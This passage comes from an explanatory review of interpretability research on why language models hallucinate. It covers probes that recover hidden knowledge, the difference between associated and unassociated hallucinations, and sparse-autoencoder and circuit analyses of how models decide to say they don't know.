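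They also sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one. For some kinds of error, where the model usually wrote a wrong answer and only occasionally the right one, choosing with the probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. The activations in these cases must contain information that favours the right answer, even though the model seldom writes it.

Gekhman and colleagues turned this idea into a measure of hidden knowledge. For each question, they collect right and wrong answers, score them all, and compute:

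K = the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher

They compute K with a probe on the model's activations and with scores that require only the model's output. If the probe gives a clearly higher K than all of those scores, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?". The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The test used two right answers and four wrong ones, which make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probabilities ranked the right answer higher in only three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five pairs correctly, with "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tied at 0.98. The probe ranked all eight correctly, but it scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.465,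 so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected that right answer.

Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, because asking Llama to check an answer worked nearly as well as probing its activations.

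For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong, so the researchers added the right one by hand. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one, although the model had never written it. The probe's correct training examples were the model's most likely answers and its incorrect ones came from random sampling, so it could have learned to prefer likely answers. Such a probe would have ranked the added answer near the bottom, which makes the result more convincing.

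Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% for the models' most likely answers to 23.7%. Picking a right answer whenever the samples included one would have raised it to 44.3%, so the probe picked a wrong answer when a right one was available on about a fifth of the questions. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of those right answers were lucky guesses.

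### False answers built on real associations

Cheang and colleagues argue that probes mostly detect whether a model is recalling something about the subject. If so, a false answer based on a strong association, such as that Obama was born in Chicago, should be hard to distinguish from a true one with a probe.

They tested this with 12,293 factual prompts on LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. After checking which answers were right, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They labelled a wrong answer an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. For LLaMA-3-8B, this gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

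They then trained detectors to tell right answers from each type of hallucination. The table gives the AUROC.

| What the detector uses | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
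| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every detector worked well on unassociated hallucinations and poorly on associated ones. The subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, predicted LLaMA's unassociated hallucinations nearly as well as the activations did. Much of a probe's performance on a typical set of errors could therefore come from detecting that the subject is obscure. Associated hallucinations made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular ones, so they may be common in everyday use.

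Training LLaMA-3-8B to decline to answer showed the same contrast. After training on unassociated hallucinations, it declined 82% of new prompts of that type, but after training on associated ones, it declined only 33% of new associated prompts.

This result follows partly from how the answers were labeled. An answer counts as an associated hallucination only if it depends on the subject's name more than the average right answer does, so associated hallucinations should resemble right answers. Cheang and colleagues concede this for their attention results, but they note that disrupting the activations at the name and at the last token also affects both kinds of answer similarly.

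They may also have probed too early. In their analysis, the last token is the end of the prompt, before the model writes its answer. If they applied their probes there too, they missed the answer tokens, where Orgad and colleagues found the clearest signal. An AUROC of 0.69 is too low to be useful but better than guessing, which suggests that the activations contain a little more than recall.

### One signal from the question, another from the answer

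Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, used 12 models and four question sets to study where a probe's information comes from when it reads the answer tokens. They blocked attention to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", in every layer up to the one the probe reads. This flipped the probe's prediction for some answers, whereas blocking attention to random words in the question made little difference. They call answers whose predictions flipped question-anchored and the rest answer-anchored.

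Next they took questions that the model had answered correctly and swapped in the key words of a different question, which made the answer wrong. The probe's classification changed much more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones. Finally, they removed the question and ran the answer alone through the model. The probe's output shifted substantially for question-anchored answers and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones.

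Sorting answers by whether the verdict flips will always produce two groups, and a verdict near the cut-off flips easily. The patching and answer-only tests are therefore important for checking whether the groups really differ, as is an earlier analysis in which the probe's reliance on the question already clustered around two separate levels.

Question-anchored answers were more often right and tended to concern popular subjects, while answer-anchored ones concerned rarer facts. So when the model lacks a fact, the probe seems to rely on the answer's wording. If the answer is only a name, the probe can't be detecting truth directly from that wording, since whether "Columbia" is right depends on the question. It could be doing so for longer answers that state a full claim, or it could be detecting how familiar or plausible the answer is.

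A question-anchored signal may not measure truth either. A probe that measured only the strong connection between Obama and Chicago, for example, would also depend on the question. Luo and colleagues didn't test associated hallucinations separately, so their results don't resolve Cheang and colleagues' objection. Treating the two signals differently does improve detection. On LLaMA-3-8B, Luo and colleagues' best method raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94 on one question set and from 0.70 to 0.79 on another.

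A probe's reading can also change without the answer becoming truer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on models' first answers and kept it fixed while a simulated user replied. When the user only asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again and the model stayed wrong, the probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose by 0.32 on questions left out of its training. The estimate also rose when the model switched to a correct answer that the user had supplied. On this model, then, the estimate rose for whichever answer the model kept or adopted. Llama-3-8B showed a similar rise on persistent errors, but the pattern didn't hold up on four other models, and Tran didn't steer any of the models to test causation.

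### Ignorance and error

A probe can't recover a fact the model never learned, but it can still flag the wrong answer, because probes are best at detecting hallucinations when the model is guessing about an unfamiliar subject.

Errors on facts the model did learn are more mixed. In cases like the Volvo bus, the activations rank the right answer first, and a probe can sometimes find it. When a strong association produces the error, the probe may give the false answer a high score. Cheang and colleagues didn't check whether their models could have supplied the right answers, so some associated hallucinations may also occur because the model doesn't know the answer.

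Errors on facts a model has learned may now be the larger problem, at least for facts found on Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts without looking at activations. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model usually gave the right answer to each of four questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a model might correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

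By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when they had to answer immediately. Failing one question out of four is enough for a fact to count as not recalled, and a passage of around 100 words may also help a model guess. When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they had failed to recall directly. Calderon and colleagues therefore suggest that the right prompt may elicit some knowledge that seems accessible only through activations.

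## How does a model decide to say that it does not know?

A model that lacks a fact can avoid hallucinating by saying that it doesn't know. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) call this "knowledge refusal" to distinguish it from refusing a request because it is dangerous.

Chatbots say that they do not know far more often when asked about obscure people than about famous ones. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measured how well a panel of models recognised different groups of people. Many models answered "unknown" for the groups that few models recognised, and almost none did for the groups that nearly all recognised. But some models never declined, and wrote a confident biography for every name. So refusal seems to depend on both the model and whether the name is familiar. Models probably differ because their developers train them differently.

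### Splitting activations into features

A single number in a model's activations usually helps to represent many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here x is the vector of activations at one token, b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each a is the strength of the matching direction at that token. Training rewards a close match to x and penalises the number of strengths above zero, so nearly all of them are zero for any given token. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature, and call it active when its strength is above zero. They work out what a feature stands for by reading texts in which it is active. They can also use its direction for steering.

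### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that respond to whether a model knows about something. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Google's Gemma 2 models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. Some labels are wrong, since a model can guess facts correctly, or know a name but miss the few facts it was asked about.

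They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name, and gave each feature a separation score:

s = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

A feature that is active on 70% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.65, the difference between the two rates. To find features for known names, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They calculated a separate score for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four, so that it had to work on all of them. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

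In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The best feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the best feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The feature for unknown names was also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

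The two features separate known from unknown names well, but not perfectly. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested them on 800 held-out names and found an AUROC of 0.874 for the known-name feature and 0.745 for the unknown-name feature. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found one with an AUROC of 0.814 in Qwen3.6-27B, a much newer and larger model. An ordinary linear probe on the same model detected unknown names better, with an AUROC of 0.887, so the autoencoder's advantage is that people can interpret its features.

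### Making the model refuse

Ferrando and colleagues next asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names, and counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I don't have access to real-time information". The model refused some of the questions without steering, and nearly all of them when steered with the unknown-name feature. The steered model even refused a question about a well-known basketball player.

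Steering with the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. For example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer with this steering. Ferrando and colleagues also edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

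The unknown-name feature also seems to interfere with recall. Early layers gather information about a name at its last token, and later attention heads copy the relevant facts to the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names, while steering with the known-name feature increased it. The unknown-name feature may therefore make the model both more likely to refuse and less able to retrieve the fact.

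Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base version of Gemma, before Google trained it to be a chatbot, but the same features also steered the chat version. They suggest that chat training connects the base model's existing familiarity signal to refusal instead of building a new detector. Google included examples in Gemma's chat training that encourage refusals to reduce hallucinations.

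Fine-tuning can also make hallucinations more common. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned three models to answer questions, including some they could not answer before, without teaching them to decline. The models gave more wrong answers on a separate test when a larger share of the training facts was unfamiliar. Changing a single feature recovered part of the lost accuracy, so the models seem to have kept some of the facts they got wrong but had trouble retrieving them.

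### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces knowledge refusal in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers, also at Anthropic, trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate the model's MLP blocks using 30 million features, then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the others on a given prompt. Because this stand-in matches the model only roughly, they checked its predictions by changing features in Claude itself. They say the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present only examples where it worked.

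When they ran Claude as a base model, without the format of a conversation, it continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said that it couldn't find a definitive record of him. Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference as follows:

1. Features that respond to the conversation format activate a group of "can't answer" features. This happens whatever the user asks, so refusal is the default.
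2. The tokens of "Michael Batkin", together with a feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features further.
3. Other features respond to the topic of sport and push the model to name one, but for Batkin this push is weaker than the push to refuse.
4. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features related to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "Basketball".

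If this is right, strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question should make Claude hallucinate. When the researchers did this, Claude named a seemingly random sport. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, it chose chess quite consistently. When the researchers weakened the "known answer" features on the Jordan question, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

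Contrary to one prediction, strengthening the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question wasn't enough to make Claude refuse. The other interventions worked only when they were strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### A familiar name and a wrong answer

A model that decides whether to refuse by whether it recognises a name will fail to refuse when it recognises the name but doesn't know the answer. For example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, Claude said it couldn't confidently name one.

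The "known answer" features were inactive on the Batson question. On the Karpathy question, several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features from the Jordan example were active, though more weakly, and suppressed the refusal. When the researchers weakened these features substantially, Claude eventually refused. Claude probably chose a deep-learning paper because it had learned that Karpathy works on deep learning, so this example doesn't quite fit Anthropic's summary, which describes such errors as cases where Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person.

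This is a single example, but Cheang and colleagues found a similar weakness in a model they trained to refuse. They trained it on unassociated hallucinations, which mostly concern obscure subjects, and it then refused only 28% of the questions that led to associated hallucinations, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago.

A better signal would respond to the whole question. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal at the end of the user's question, using only questions the model had tried to answer. In an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the best feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on passages about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

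### Does the model rely on these features?

Ferrando and colleagues steered with a vector about twice the normal size of the activations. A vector that large could cause refusals through parts of the model that the feature doesn't normally affect. Che and Li tested this possibility on Gemma 2 2B. They first repeated the original steering on 400 questions about unknown names, which raised refusals from 33% to 79%.

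They then set the unknown-name feature to a value near the top of its normal range, only at the last token of the name. Refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting the feature at that same token to the much higher value that the original steering reaches raised refusals by 12 points. So most of the 46-point rise in the repeat of the original experiment probably came from steering the later tokens as well.

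Che and Li also swapped values between matched questions about known and unknown names. If a feature carries the decision to refuse, copying its value from a question about an unknown name should make the model refuse a question about a known one, and copying in the other direction should remove the refusal. The table shows the share of the natural difference in refusals that each swap reproduced or removed. The last two rows use a difference-of-means direction between known and unknown names instead of a single feature.

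| What Che and Li swapped | Refusal added to known names | Refusal removed from unknown names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-name feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, known-name feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, difference of means | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, difference of means | 89% | 7% |

No single feature had an effect clearly different from zero, although with only 148 pairs of questions, the test could have missed a modest effect. The difference-of-means directions worked much better. In Llama, adding the direction was almost enough to cause a refusal, but removing it made little difference, perhaps because other signals also lead to refusal or because later layers compensate. In Gemma, removing the direction mattered more than adding it.

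This doesn't directly contradict the earlier experiment in which editing the weights reduced refusals, since that edit affected every layer and token, while Che and Li changed one token at one layer. When they separately tested a direction for refusing instructions, removing it everywhere had a much larger effect than removing it in one place. The familiarity signal may also be spread over many places. But their results show that Gemma relies less on the single feature than the original steering experiment suggested.

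Vicentino's experiments on Qwen3.6-27B are also discouraging. Steering with the single best feature didn't improve the model's decisions about when to refuse. Switching off 200 selected features had a far larger effect than switching off 200 random ones, but it raised wrong answers about known names from 62% to 77% and lowered right answers from 8% to 0%.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found the same gap between detecting an unknown name and acting on it. They put 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones to Gemma 2 2B. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two sets perfectly. One feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but making it up to 50 times stronger didn't increase refusals. Adding the difference-of-means direction made the model invent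 more answers.

Many of the invented names look odd, which makes the perfect detection less impressive. A simple measurement of the name's token, taken before the first layer, classified 83% of them correctly. Galeone and colleagues steered more successfully with a mixture of two directions, built from words that typically open cautious answers and refusals. On harder questions about plausible inventions, such as the Treaty of Valmora, this mixture raised refusals from 13% to 60%, while causing false refusals on about 2% of questions about real things.

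### A late push toward refusal

Work on newer models gives a different picture of how the decision develops. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models from five families, including Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Phi-4. Their questions were unanswerable for reasons other than an unfamiliar name. Some had no definite answer, and others came with a text from which the necessary information was missing. Just before the model starts its reply, they compute:

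Δ = (score of the likeliest token that begins an answer) − (score of the likeliest token that begins a refusal)

A positive Δ means that the model leans toward answering, and the sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions but was still positive for 27% of them.

Nguyen and colleagues then traced Δ to individual attention heads and MLP blocks. In all ten models, the parts they call commitment-promoting tended to appear in earlier layers than those they call abstention-promoting. On average, even when a model eventually refused, the balance favoured answering until about 80% of the way through its layers. They conclude that models hallucinate because the push toward refusal is too late and too weak.

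This seems to be the opposite of Claude's default refusal, but the two studies may be compatible. They used different models and questions, and Nguyen and colleagues measured only how much each part of the model contributes directly to the first word of the reply. That measurement could miss a "can't answer" feature that is active early and affects the word only through later layers.

Some of their results are also hard to reconcile with their account. Switching off the commitment-promoting parts made the models more likely to answer, with 31.7% of decisions flipping toward answering and 3.4% toward refusal. One possible reason is that the label refers to parts that promote answering more strongly on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Such parts may help the model distinguish the two kinds of question rather than simply push it to answer.

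Whichever explanation is right, the models had information about answerability that they didn't fully use. A small classifier trained on the contributions of these parts chose correctly between answering and refusing 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own preferences. It also reduced refusals of answerable questions from 32% to 13%. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the classifier catches wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the one about Karpathy.
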